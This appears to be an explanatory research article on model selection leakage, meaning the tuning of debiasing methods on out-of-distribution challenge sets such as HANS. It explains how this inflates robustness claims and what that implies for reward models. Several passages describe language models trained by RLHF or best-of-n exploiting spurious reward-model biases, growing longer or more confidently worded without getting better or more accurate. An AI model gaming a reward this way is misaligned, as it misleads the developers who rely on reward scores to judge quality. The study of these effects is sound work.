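# Model selection leakage in tests of robustness to unknown biases, and what it means for reward models

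## Reward models, spurious biases and how a model gets chosen

Model selection leakage occurs when someone uses information about a supposedly held-out test distribution to choose among machine learning models. It matters most in robustness research, where a team tests a model on data unlike its training data and reports the score as evidence of how the model will cope with unforeseen conditions. If the team also used the test data to pick the model's settings or to decide which training run to report, its choices already drew on information about those conditions, so the score will tend to be too high.

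Model selection also matters for reward models, the learned scoring functions that developers use to train chatbots. Researchers keep finding that these scores depend on features that should not affect them, and some debiasing methods are said to protect against such dependencies even when nobody has identified them yet. The credibility of that claim depends a good deal on how researchers chose the model they tested.

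### What a reward model is

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher for better responses. Developers usually build it by adding a small linear layer to a language model, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, each with a label from a person or an AI system marking the better one. The standard recipe borrows the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that response i beats response j is σ(r_i − r_j). Here r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss for one pair is then

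loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

and training adjusts the model to make the average loss small. Only differences count: adding ten points to every score changes nothing.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, give an example of two responses with real scores. The prompt is a question about why leaves change color in autumn. One response is long, has bold text and several paragraphs, and invents an "autumn hormone". The other is short, plain and correct. FsfairX, an openly available reward model, scored the false response −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468. By the formula, this gap of 0.0156 means that FsfairX's scores imply a probability of about 50.4% that the false response is better.

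If this pair were in the training data with the correct answer marked as chosen, the loss would be about 0.70, and the update would raise the short answer's score relative to the long one's. Once the short answer led by two points, the model would give it an 88% chance of being the chosen one, and the loss would fall to 0.13. But one pair has little effect on the average loss. If the longer response is chosen in most of the other pairs, adding some score for length also lowers the average loss, and the loss function does not distinguish this from learning what a good answer is.

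Even a gap of 0.0156 becomes harmful when developers optimize a language model against the score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they adjust the language model so that its responses receive more reward. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n responses and keep the one with the highest score. Both methods amplify anything that raises the score, whether or not it makes the response better.

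In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained through optimization comes from longer responses. On WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to questions, optimization raised the average response length from 100 to 230 tokens. When they grouped responses of similar length, improvement within the groups accounted for 2% of the total gain in reward, and the rest came from moving to longer responses. The within-group share was higher on a dialogue dataset (27%) and a technical one (53%). They also trained a model with length as the only reward. On WebGPT, it beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the model trained with the learned reward model. AI judges made those comparisons, and Singhal and colleagues warn that the judges may favor length too.

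*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that training data with less than 1% biased examples can significantly bias a reward model toward a particular format, and that the usual optimization methods then easily exploit this bias.

Recent evidence casts doubt on listing these faults and fixing them one by one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of a major benchmark, and still found problems with length, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) and overconfidence. They also described two new problems, sensitivity to the order of answers and to the writing style of particular language models. The makers of several newer reward models had curated the data to remove the preference for long answers, but these models now penalized verbosity and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy right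 one.

Many of the same researchers studied how changing the reward affects the language model trained on it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty to the reward while training a small language model. The responses got shorter, as intended, but they also became more confident in tone, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. The rise in confidence and the drop in accuracy did not appear without the penalty, so the penalty caused them, not RLHF as such. A developer who had checked only length would have called this a success, which is why protection against biases that nobody has named would be useful in practice.

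### Known biases, unknown biases and families

A bias, or spurious feature, is a surface property that predicts the label or preference in the training data but is not what the label is about. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) write the first part of this definition as a formula: an attribute a is suspect for label y when P(Y = y | A = a) differs from P(Y = y) in the training data. The second part is needed because features that ought to predict the label also satisfy this inequality. A correlation in the data also doesn't prove that a trained model uses it, so Ravuru and Srivastava edit the feature out of a text, keep the meaning, and measure whether the model's prediction changes. They developed their method for text classifiers, but its search for suspect patterns in the data also found spurious correlations in RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models.

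Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, call a bias unknown when the available information about it is too imprecise for existing debiasing methods to identify the examples that carry it. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, make a similar distinction for reward models. They prove one theorem for when the researcher has a measurable proxy for the spurious property, such as response length, and another for when the researcher has none.

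Both definitions depend on what the training method receives. A stricter definition, which is more useful for judging claims of robustness, counts a bias as unknown only if the designers neither named nor used it when they built *and tuned* the method. If a training procedure takes no input about length, but its designers chose its settings because they handled length bias well, then length is a known bias under the stricter definition.

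There is also a middle ground, where the biases used for tuning and testing differ but belong to the same family, meaning a group of related biases. JudgeBiasBench, one of the test sets in *BiasReducer* (2026), groups seven biases under superficial quality: length, authority, beauty, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness. A family can also be narrower, such as all biases related to length. A method tuned on character count may well help against a preference for many paragraphs, since long responses tend to have more of them, but this would be weak evidence that it helps against a preference for flattery.

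In-distribution data come from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution data come from a source where the relation between features and labels differs. A challenge set is a test set built so that relying on one particular bias gives wrong answers. For example, in the hard setting of RM-Bench, a reward model benchmark, the better response in each pair always has the plainer style.

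### What counts as choosing a model

Developers normally split their data into three sets, using the training set to fit each model's parameters, the validation set to compare candidate models, and the test set to evaluate the chosen one. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) advises using the test set sparingly, ideally once per project. It notes that leaderboards can leak information about the test set even when nobody sees the labels, because the reported scores contain some of that information.

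Model selection is any choice among trained or trainable models. It includes choosing hyperparameters, the settings that govern training, such as the learning rate or the strength of a debiasing penalty. It also includes choosing a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at some point in training, so deciding when to stop training is model selection too. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) point out in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* that the official example code for PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, evaluates the model after every pass through the training data and keeps the best copy. The code runs this evaluation on a data split that many papers also use to report their results.

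The random seed can also be selected. It sets the initial weights and the order of the data, and has no meaning beyond the run. Yet the developers of BERT, a 2018 language model that recurs in this literature, ran several random restarts on small tasks and kept the one that did best on the development set. Architectures and variants of a method can be selected too. A team that tries four versions of its loss function and reports only one has made a selection, even if it tuned nothing else.

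If ten groups each try an idea, and only the two whose ideas improved a well-known test score write papers, publication selects for the highest scores just as a tuning script would. Fregonara and colleagues list publication bias among the ways a test set unintentionally becomes less reliable.

They also dispute how much harm ordinary test-set tuning does, because they found that the inflation in scores was mostly small and the ranking of models nearly unchanged. But their training, validation and test data all came from the same pool, so validation and test scores tend to favor the same candidate. In many of their runs, the same configuration scored best on both. A challenge set is deliberately different from the training data, so their results don't show that tuning on one does similarly little harm.

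### Language inference and HANS

The best-known challenge set in this area tests natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. Models are usually trained on MNLI, which has 392,702 sentence pairs, each labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI were relying on word matches instead of meaning. They named three shortcuts and built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to expose them.

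| Heuristic | Rule | A pair where the rule fails | MNLI examples for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The premise implies any sentence made of its words | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | The premise implies any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 1,274 / 72 |
| Constituent | The premise implies any complete phrase or clause inside it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 1,004 / 58 |

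Every constituent is a subsequence and every subsequence overlaps fully with the premise, so the counts in the upper rows include those below. A model would learn the shortcuts because the rules hold far more often than they fail. In 133 of the 261 counterexamples, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, and a model could handle those with a separate rule about negation while keeping the shortcuts.

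For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, for a total of 30,000 pairs, half of them entailments. They made sure no example for one heuristic also fell under a narrower one, used only nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, and merged contradiction and neutral into a single label, non-entailment.

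A model that always follows the heuristics answers "entailment" every time. It scores 50%, getting the 15,000 entailments right and the other 15,000 examples wrong. A model that guesses at random also scores about 50%, so telling the two apart requires separate scores for each half. All four models that McCoy and colleagues tested were almost perfect on the entailments and mostly below 10% on the rest. Crowd workers scored 75% and 77% on the two halves.

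McCoy and colleagues also added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, and most models then did very well on HANS. When they left some sentence types out of the added examples, the models improved on only some of those types. BERT scored 0% on passive sentences that entail the hypothesis, probably because the passive sentences in its training data did not entail theirs. It isn't hard to get a high score on a challenge set once its pattern is known, but the improvement may not extend to other kinds of sentences.

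HANS is still in use, and Ravuru and Srivastava reported results on it in August 2026. The idea behind it is also used for reward models, where Shinoda and colleagues measure an overlap bias as the share of a response's tokens that also occur in the prompt.

### When a test set can stand in for an unknown bias

Researchers can't test a model on a bias that nobody knows about, so they simulate the situation. They take a known bias, such as word overlap, develop a method as though they had never heard of it, and test it on HANS at the end. Utama and colleagues describe their experiments this way, with the challenge sets used "strictly for evaluation".

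A test set can simulate an unknown bias only if nobody chose any part of the method by looking at results on it. Otherwise, the score measures how well the method handles a bias its designers could tune against. That may be worth knowing, but it isn't a measure of robustness to unknown biases. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), a critique of evaluation practice in visual question answering, calls tuning on such a test set a subtle form of overfitting that "defeats the purpose of the benchmark".

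Tuning on separate examples does not prevent this leakage if they come from the test distribution. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) tuned on development sets from the same out-of-distribution source as its test sets, and acknowledged that this was not ideal because it lets in information about that distribution. The definition of model selection leakage refers to the test *distribution* because the leaked information is the direction of the bias, which a few hundred new examples reveal about as well as the test set itself.

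Selecting a model on data from the test distribution is legitimate if the authors declare it, and is then called oracle selection. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) treats the difference between the oracle score and the score after in-distribution selection as a measure of possible leakage. However, the oracle score cannot be used to predict performance on a new bias. *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021) objects that it is unrealistic to assume access to the test distribution when choosing a model.

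Several groups justified tuning on the test set by saying they had no out-of-distribution validation set. Validation data from the training source contain the bias, so a model that relies on it still scores well on them. A weaker form of leakage may be unavoidable, because HANS has been public since 2019 and anyone who designs a debiasing method for language inference today knows which kinds of idea have raised HANS scores before.

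Much of the evidence on the selection problem comes from classifiers older than today's reward models, because researchers documented the problem in detail in those classifiers. That evidence is relevant to reward models because a reward model is also a classifier, one that compares pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes its training as "logistic regression on reward differences".

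## How choosing on the test distribution inflates a score

Suppose a team trains a debiasing method with 20 settings, scores each resulting model on HANS, and reports the highest score. Even if no setting is really better than the others, the scores will differ, and chance will determine which one the team reports.

### The best of several scores

Write the measured score of configuration j as

X_j = μ + s · Z_j

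where μ is the mean that all the configurations share, s is the standard deviation of the scores around it, and Z_j is a draw from the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The configuration with the largest Z has the largest score, so the expected best score is

μ + s · e_m

where e_m is the expected maximum of m independent standard normal draws. The probability that all m draws fall below a value z is Φ(z)^m, where Φ(z) is the probability for a single draw. This shrinks as m grows, so the maximum rises, but it rises slowly:

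| Configurations tried (m) | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum (e_m) | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 | 2.51 |

The first few tries inflate the score most. Trying five configurations adds 1.16 standard deviations, while going from 20 to 100 adds only 0.64. A team that tried five configurations can therefore expect almost half as much inflation as a team that tried a hundred.

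In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) make a similar argument that does not rely on the normal distribution. If K independent error estimates are each equally likely to fall above or below the true error, the probability that at least one falls below it is 1 − (1/2)^K, or about 97% for five estimates.

They also ran the experiment on at least 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 40 samples in two classes and 6,000 gene measurements per sample. Both classes had the same distribution, so no classifier could do better than chance. They then tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation, which trains on most of the samples, tests on the rest, and repeats until every sample has been used for testing. The lowest cross-validated error averaged 37.8% for one kind and 41.7% for the other. On 20,000 fresh samples, both had an error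 of 50%. For more than a fifth of the datasets, the cross-validated estimate was over 20 percentage points too low.

Since no setting could beat guessing, the 12.2-point gap for the first classifier came entirely from choosing the lowest estimate. The formula predicts a gap of about this size. If the 40 predictions were independent, the standard error would be 7.9 points, and the best of ten independent tries would gain about 12 points.

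HANS has 30,000 samples, far more than forty. Whether selection on HANS matters therefore depends on how large s is there, which depends on what makes the scores differ.

### Three sources of spread

*Sampling error.* A test set is a finite sample, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. If a model has accuracy p on n independent examples, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 65% accuracy on 30,000 examples, that is 0.28 points, so picking the best of 20 such models inflates the score by about 0.5 points. Testing the winner on fresh examples would remove this gain.

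The 0.5 may be somewhat too high, because models trained on the same data tend to get the same examples wrong. Their scores then move up and down together, so picking the highest-scoring model inflates the score less.

But the estimate may also be far too low, because the HANS examples are not independent. They come from only 30 templates, and a model that handles one sentence from a template will probably handle most of the others. This matters if the score is supposed to describe how a model copes with misleading word overlap in general, rather than only on those 30 templates, because the templates are then the real sample. In the extreme case, where a model gets either all or none of a template's examples right, the effective sample size is 30, the standard error is 8.7 points, and the best of 20 could gain 16 points. The actual gain is somewhere in between, and scores for each template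 would help narrow it down.

Two models trained with the same method but different random seeds usually score about the same on in-distribution data, but they may not on a challenge set. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) trained each of their models five times. The standard deviation of ordinary BERT's score was 0.3 points on MNLI (in-distribution) and 1.1 on HANS (the challenge set).

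The spread was larger for a debiasing method called product-of-experts. It trains the main model alongside a weak model that sees only the biased features, and multiplies the two models' predicted probabilities. Examples that the weak model already solves then leave little error to correct, so the main model learns mostly from the others. Its accuracy on HANS averaged 69.2% with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. By the formula, the best of 20 runs would score about 4.9 points above that average, so a team that reported its best run would report about 74.1%.

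A standard deviation from five runs is a rough estimate. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the 2.6 estimate is about 1.6 to 7.5. Utama and colleagues reported averages, so their figures don't include this kind of inflation.

Testing on new HANS examples would mostly not reveal that a run was lucky. If sampling error is only about 0.28 points, nearly all of the 2.6-point spread reflects real differences between the trained models, and the model that scored 74.1% really is better at HANS than the others. The mistake is to credit the method with that score. Retraining is needed to find the problem, because anyone who trains a new model with the same method should expect 69.2%.

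*Bias-specific fit.* Settings can also differ in how well they suit the particular bias in the test set. Suppose a method penalizes the use of suspicious features. The penalty strength that works best against word overlap may be too weak or too strong for a bias that involves negation words. The advantage of the best setting is real and repeatable. It would persist with new seeds or a million new HANS examples, because the bias would be the same. Only a test on a different bias would show that the advantage doesn't carry over.

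*Mind the Trade-off* has suggestive evidence that such differences are large. It compares three debiasing methods on HANS and on PAWS, a challenge set of question pairs that share most of their words but usually aren't paraphrases. The weak model used the same kind of word-overlap features for both. On HANS, learned-mixin, a variant of product-of-experts, came last with 64.9%, behind product-of-experts (69.2%) and the paper's own method, confidence regularization (69.1%). On the PAWS pairs that are not paraphrases, learned-mixin came first with 51.7%, ahead of product-of-experts (49.9%) and confidence regularization (19.8%).

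This comparison is imperfect because the models for PAWS had different training data, and confidence regularization did much better than the others on the pairs that *are* paraphrases (91.0%, against about 70%). It also compares different methods rather than settings of one method. Still, someone who had used HANS to choose a method for non-paraphrases in PAWS would have rejected the best of the three. Both test sets are about word overlap, so there is even less reason to expect the ranking to hold for an unrelated bias.

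### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. A team has 20 configurations of a method, and each configuration's score on the challenge set is the sum of a common mean and three independent effects:

- an effect that is the same for every bias, with a standard deviation of 1 point
- an effect specific to the bias in this challenge set, with a standard deviation of 2 points
- noise from the random seed and the finite test sample, with a standard deviation of 1 point

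Variances of independent effects add, so the scores have a variance of 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 and a standard deviation of 2.45. The best of 20 configurations therefore looks 1.87 × 2.45 = 4.6 points better than the average one.

To predict how the selected model will do elsewhere, the team needs to know how much of its lead of 4.6 comes from each effect. Selection depends only on the total, so if the effects are normally distributed, each one contributes on average in proportion to its variance. The shared effect therefore accounts for a sixth of the lead, the bias-specific effect for two thirds and noise for the remaining sixth.

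| Effect | Standard deviation | Part of the winner's lead | Left after retraining and testing on fresh examples of the same bias | Left on a new bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared across biases | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Specific to this bias | 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Noise | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.45 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

If the team checks its result by retraining the winning configuration with new seeds and testing it on newly generated examples from the same challenge set, the lead shrinks from 4.6 to 3.8 points. The team can correctly conclude that most of its result has replicated for the bias it tested, but the original figure is still six times too large as an estimate of the lead on unknown biases.

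Better measurement would barely help. Unlimited test examples and averaging over many seeds would remove the noise, but the apparent lead would be 4.2 points and the lead on a new bias would still be about 0.8. Trying more configurations doesn't change the proportion of the lead that carries over to a new bias either. With 100 configurations, the winner would look 6.1 points better than average and be 1.0 better on a new bias.

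Tuning on the challenge set still helps in this example, since 0.8 is more than the team could expect from picking a configuration at random. But this assumes that some settings help against biases in general. If the settings that work best against one bias make another worse, the expected gain on the new bias can be negative. Something similar happened when Lamparth and colleagues penalized length and got more overconfident answers.

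The result depends mostly on the ratio of shared to bias-specific variance. Estimating that ratio requires scoring the same configurations on several biases, because a single challenge set isn't enough.

### Tuning only the new method

A paper on debiasing usually claims a gain over a baseline, and selection can inflate either side of that comparison. If a team tries m configurations of its own method and k of the baseline, the expected gain it reports is

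(μ_new + s_new · e_m) − (μ_base + s_base · e_k)

If the team runs the baseline once with standard settings, then k = 1 and e_k = 0, so nothing offsets the inflation in the new method's score. In the illustration, if the new method is on average no better than the baseline, tuning only the new method makes it look 4.6 points better. If the team also tries 20 configurations of the baseline, and their scores are as spread out as the new method's, the expected gain is zero, which is correct.

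The spreads are often unequal, however. Ordinary training has no debiasing strength to adjust, and BERT's HANS scores varied less between runs than those of product-of-experts. In *Mind the Trade-off*, the average HANS score for product-of-experts is 8.1 points higher than BERT's. Comparing the best of 20 product-of-experts runs with BERT's average would increase the gap to 13.0 points. Using the best of 20 runs for both would give a gap of 10.9 points, still 2.8 too high.

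Reporting each method's best run on the test distribution can make one method look better than another even when their averages are nearly equal and both are treated the same way. Product-of-experts and confidence regularization have almost the same average on HANS, but product-of-experts has a standard deviation of 2.6 points and confidence regularization has one of 1.2. If a paper reported the best of 20 runs for each, product-of-experts would seem to lead by almost three points, only because its scores vary more.

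Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed with real data how unequal treatment can produce a false result. They compared three similar classifiers on 13 benchmark datasets, each with many splits into training and test data. When they tuned every classifier separately for each split, they found no significant difference. Then they tuned one of the three, kernel ridge regression, by a method that was common at the time. They tuned it on only the first five splits and used the median of those settings for all the splits. Kernel ridge regression now beat the other two at the 95% significance level, a difference they call "entirely spurious".

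The shortcut lowered the error only partly because it reused test examples. It still lowered the error in a simulation where the training and test data never overlapped, because the median of five tuned settings is more stable than any one of them. Applying the same biased shortcut to every classifier didn't make the comparison fair. When Cawley and Talbot tried this, the shortcut helped kernel ridge regression significantly more than a rival classifier on five of the 13 datasets.

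Another of their experiments is closer to tuning on a test set. They tuned kernel ridge regression once on all the available data and then estimated its error by cross-validation with those settings fixed. On all 13 datasets, the estimated error was 0.02 to 1.19 points lower than when they tuned properly inside each fold. They tuned only two hyperparameters, yet the bias was often about as large as the typical difference between competitive algorithms.

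Selecting on noise can lead to a worse model as well as a misleading score. Cawley and Talbot compared a simple version of the classifier with a more flexible one that has a separate setting for every input feature. The flexible version can always reproduce the simple one, so with perfect selection it would never do worse. On a heart disease dataset, it did better on the criterion used for tuning, but its test error was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version. Debiasing methods that add several settings to ordinary training create more opportunities for the same mistake.

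### Why heavy reuse of ImageNet and Kaggle did little harm

A serious objection to this is that researchers have tuned on the same few test sets for years without making them worthless, which we would not expect if selection inflated scores so easily.

In theory, scores could be inflated by even more than the formula for the best of m suggests, because researchers see earlier scores before they design the next model. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) cites a result that someone who deliberately exploits this feedback can inflate accuracy by on the order of √(i/N) after i evaluations on a test set of N examples. ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, has 50,000 test examples, so 500 evaluations could inflate accuracy by around ten percentage points, up to a constant factor.

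Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked whether anything like this had happened. They built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The pattern of these drops doesn't fit a decade of tuning on the test set. Later models had the most opportunity to adapt to the old test images, so tuning should have made them lose the most, but they lost less than earlier models. The best CIFAR-10 model dropped from 98.4% to 95.5%, while one of the oldest approaches dropped from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded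 that the new images were slightly harder.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle shows contestants their score on a public part of the test set and decides the winner on a private part. One competition had over 35,000 submissions. Even so, public scores usually overstated private ones by less than one percentage point of accuracy, if at all.

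More recent studies of tuning have reached similar conclusions. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overfitting from hyperparameter tuning in about 60% of the runs it analyzed. Fregonara and colleagues measured how much higher a model scores when its settings are chosen on the test set instead of a validation set. The average gain per architecture ranged from 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and from 0.99 to 1.58 on MRPC, a much smaller dataset of paraphrases. When they tested the selected CIFAR-10 settings on the new images that Recht and colleagues had collected, the gain could not be distinguished from noise.

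This is good evidence that sampling error does little harm on large test sets. It may be a little too reassuring for HANS, which has two classes, while ImageNet has a thousand. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that having many classes makes a test set harder to overfit. But the formula gave an inflation of only half a point for a test set of 30,000 examples, which is consistent with the ImageNet evidence.

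These studies could hardly have detected the other two sources. A Kaggle submission is a fixed list of predictions, so a lucky training run raises both the public and private scores. Kaggle also normally splits the test set at random, so settings that happen to suit the peculiarities of the data suit both parts equally well. Comparing the two scores therefore isolates sampling error, because only the examples differ.

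Recht and colleagues make the distinction themselves. They write L_S for a model's error on the old test set S and L_S′ for its error on the new one, S′. D and D′ are the distributions behind the two sets. The difference between the two errors is then

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, which grows when researchers fit their models to the particular examples in S. The last is ordinary sampling error in the new set. When a team tunes on HANS and then tests on an unknown bias, any fit specific to the biases in HANS appears in the middle bracket, the distribution gap, because D is the distribution of HANS examples and D′ is the distribution of examples with the new bias. This gap can be large even when a study finds a negligible adaptivity gap.

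The ranking of models in these image benchmarks survived a large distribution gap, which a defender of test-set tuning could fairly cite. This suggests that when the new data are somewhat harder images of the same kind, most of what makes one model better than another is shared between the two test sets. In the terms of the illustration, the shared variance is much larger than the specific variance. But the difference between a challenge set and a new bias is more fundamental, and the reversal between HANS and PAWS suggests that rankings are less stable there.

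The exceptions on Kaggle also support this reading. In the few competitions where Roelofs and colleagues found large gaps between public and private scores, the test set was usually very small or its public and private parts came from different distributions. The researchers suggest that distribution shift may be a more pressing problem than test-set reuse.

The small effect that Fregonara and colleagues measured has the same limit. Their validation and test data came from one pool, so a setting that really suits the test data does well under both selection procedures, and its advantage cancels out of the comparison. With MNLI for validation and HANS for testing, the gap between the procedures would also include any advantage a setting has on HANS in particular.

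## Language inference methods tuned on the HANS challenge set

Several debiasing methods for language inference got part of their HANS scores from settings that researchers chose by looking at HANS results. Most of the researchers disclosed this, and two groups also reported scores without the tuning, which gives an idea of how much the tuning helped.

### How the methods weaken a shortcut

The methods in this group start with a bias-only model, a weak classifier that can learn the shortcut but not much else. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, built theirs from five features of a sentence pair, such as whether the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise and what share of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. They trained this model on MNLI, froze it, and used its predictions to adjust the training of the main model. At test time,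 they used the main model alone.

These features closely match the heuristics that HANS exposes. Clark and colleagues were open about this and only claimed to protect against known biases.

The main model gives the correct label of a training pair probability p, and the bias-only model gives it probability b. The ordinary loss for the pair is −log p, and the methods change this loss in different ways.

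*Example reweighting* multiplies the loss by 1 − b, so pairs that the shortcut already solves count for less:

loss = −(1 − b) · log p

It has no setting for how strongly to debias.

*Debiased focal loss* adds one. Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, raise the weight to a power γ:

loss = −(1 − b)^γ · log p

With γ = 0 this is ordinary training, with γ = 1 it is example reweighting, and larger values discount biased pairs more heavily. (The formula in their paper lacks the minus sign, but *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) includes it.)

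*Product of experts* multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label c and rescales the results to sum to 1:

q_c = p_c · b_c / Σ_k p_k · b_k

The loss is −log q for the correct label. The standard version has no strength setting either.

Multiplying the probabilities is justified if, for any given label, the biased features are independent of everything else in the pair. Clark and colleagues tested a case where they aren't, by adding to MNLI pairs one token that usually indicated the label and another that marked the pairs where the first token was random. On the marked pairs, a product-of-experts model gave the label suggested by the first token an average probability of 22.5%, when an unbiased model would have given it about 33%. Because the second token indicated when the bias-only model was likely to be wrong, the main model learned to compensate in advance for that model's predictions.

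*Learned-mixin* is their solution. The main model computes a number g for each pair, which is never negative and determines how much the bias-only model counts:

q_c = p_c · b_c^g / Σ_k p_k · b_k^g

With g = 1 this is product of experts, and with g = 0 it is ordinary training. But the main model can set g close to 0 and learn the shortcut. On Adversarial SQuAD, a challenge set for reading comprehension, g averaged only 0.13 and the method did no better than ordinary training.

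Clark and colleagues therefore added a penalty w · H to the loss. H is the entropy of the bias-only model's predictions after the exponent g is applied, and it is high when those predictions are spread evenly over the labels. Penalizing it pushes g up. In the Adversarial SQuAD experiment, the average g rose to 5.16 and the score rose from 42.3 to 51.8. This version, which they call learned-mixin +H, requires the experimenter to choose w.

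### One sentence pair under different settings

Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, give an example from MNLI's development set, the pair "right after the war" and "Just after the war ended". Their bias model gave the correct label, entailment, a probability of 0.95, and their main model gave it 0.74.

Suppose the training data contained this pair and a second pair with the same predictions, but whose correct label was neutral. Suppose also that each model divided the remaining probability equally between the other two labels. The second pair is a counterexample to the shortcut, and its b is only 0.025. The table shows how strongly each method pushes up the score of the correct label, relative to ordinary training.

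| Method | Pair that fits the shortcut | Counterexample | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 4.4 |
| Example reweighting (γ = 1) | 0.05 | 0.98 | 20 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.0025 | 0.95 | 380 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 3 | 0.000125 | 0.93 | 7,400 |
| Learned-mixin, g = 0.5 | 0.21 | 1.12 | 5.4 |
| Product of experts (g = 1) | 0.035 | 1.14 | 32 |
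| Learned-mixin, g = 2 | 0.0009 | 1.15 | 1,200 |

A small change in the strength setting γ can decide whether training still rewards the shortcut. In MNLI, pairs that fit the lexical overlap heuristic outnumber those that contradict it by about 8 to 1. If all these pairs had the probabilities above, the fitting pairs would have almost twice the total influence of the counterexamples at γ = 0.5, while the counterexamples would have more than twice the influence of the fitting pairs at γ = 1. Real pairs vary, so the exact value of γ at which the counterexamples begin to outweigh the fitting pairs will differ from what this calculation gives.

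### What each study tuned, and on which data

Ghaddar and colleagues write that they "tune our method hyperparameters on the OOD sets", meaning the out-of-distribution test sets. They cite four papers as precedents: *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering* (Grand and Belinkov, 2019), *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, and *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020).

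| Study and method | Setting | Data used to choose it | HANS, ordinary BERT | HANS, method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, reweighting | No strength setting | None | 62.40 | 69.19 | 6.8 |
| Clark and colleagues, learned-mixin +H | Penalty w | The test set | 62.40 | 66.15 | 3.8 |
| Grand and Belinkov | Strength of an adversarial penalty | The visual question answering test set | Not tested | Not tested | – |
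| Mahabadi and colleagues, focal loss, γ = 2 | γ | None (left at its default) | 61.88 | 69.26 | 7.4 |
| Mahabadi and colleagues, focal loss, γ = 3 | γ, from five values | Not named, apparently HANS | 61.88 | 71.95 | 10.1 |
| *Mixed Capacity Ensembles* | Weight of the smaller model's loss | Development sets for other biases, not HANS | 61.04 | 64.43 | 3.4 |
| Sanh and colleagues, product of experts | Size of the weak model, training settings | Not named with the settings | 62.43 | 68.77 | 6.3 |
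| Ghaddar and colleagues | One layer and two thresholds | HANS and two other test sets | 62.4 | 71.2 | 8.8 |

There is less precedent for tuning on HANS itself than the four citations suggest. Grand and Belinkov selected on a test set, but in visual question answering, where Clark and colleagues had also found their precedent. *Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, a later paper by the same three researchers as *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, says they did not tune on HANS. They reused the settings from MNLI Hard, a set of MNLI pairs that a classifier gets wrong when it sees only the hypothesis.

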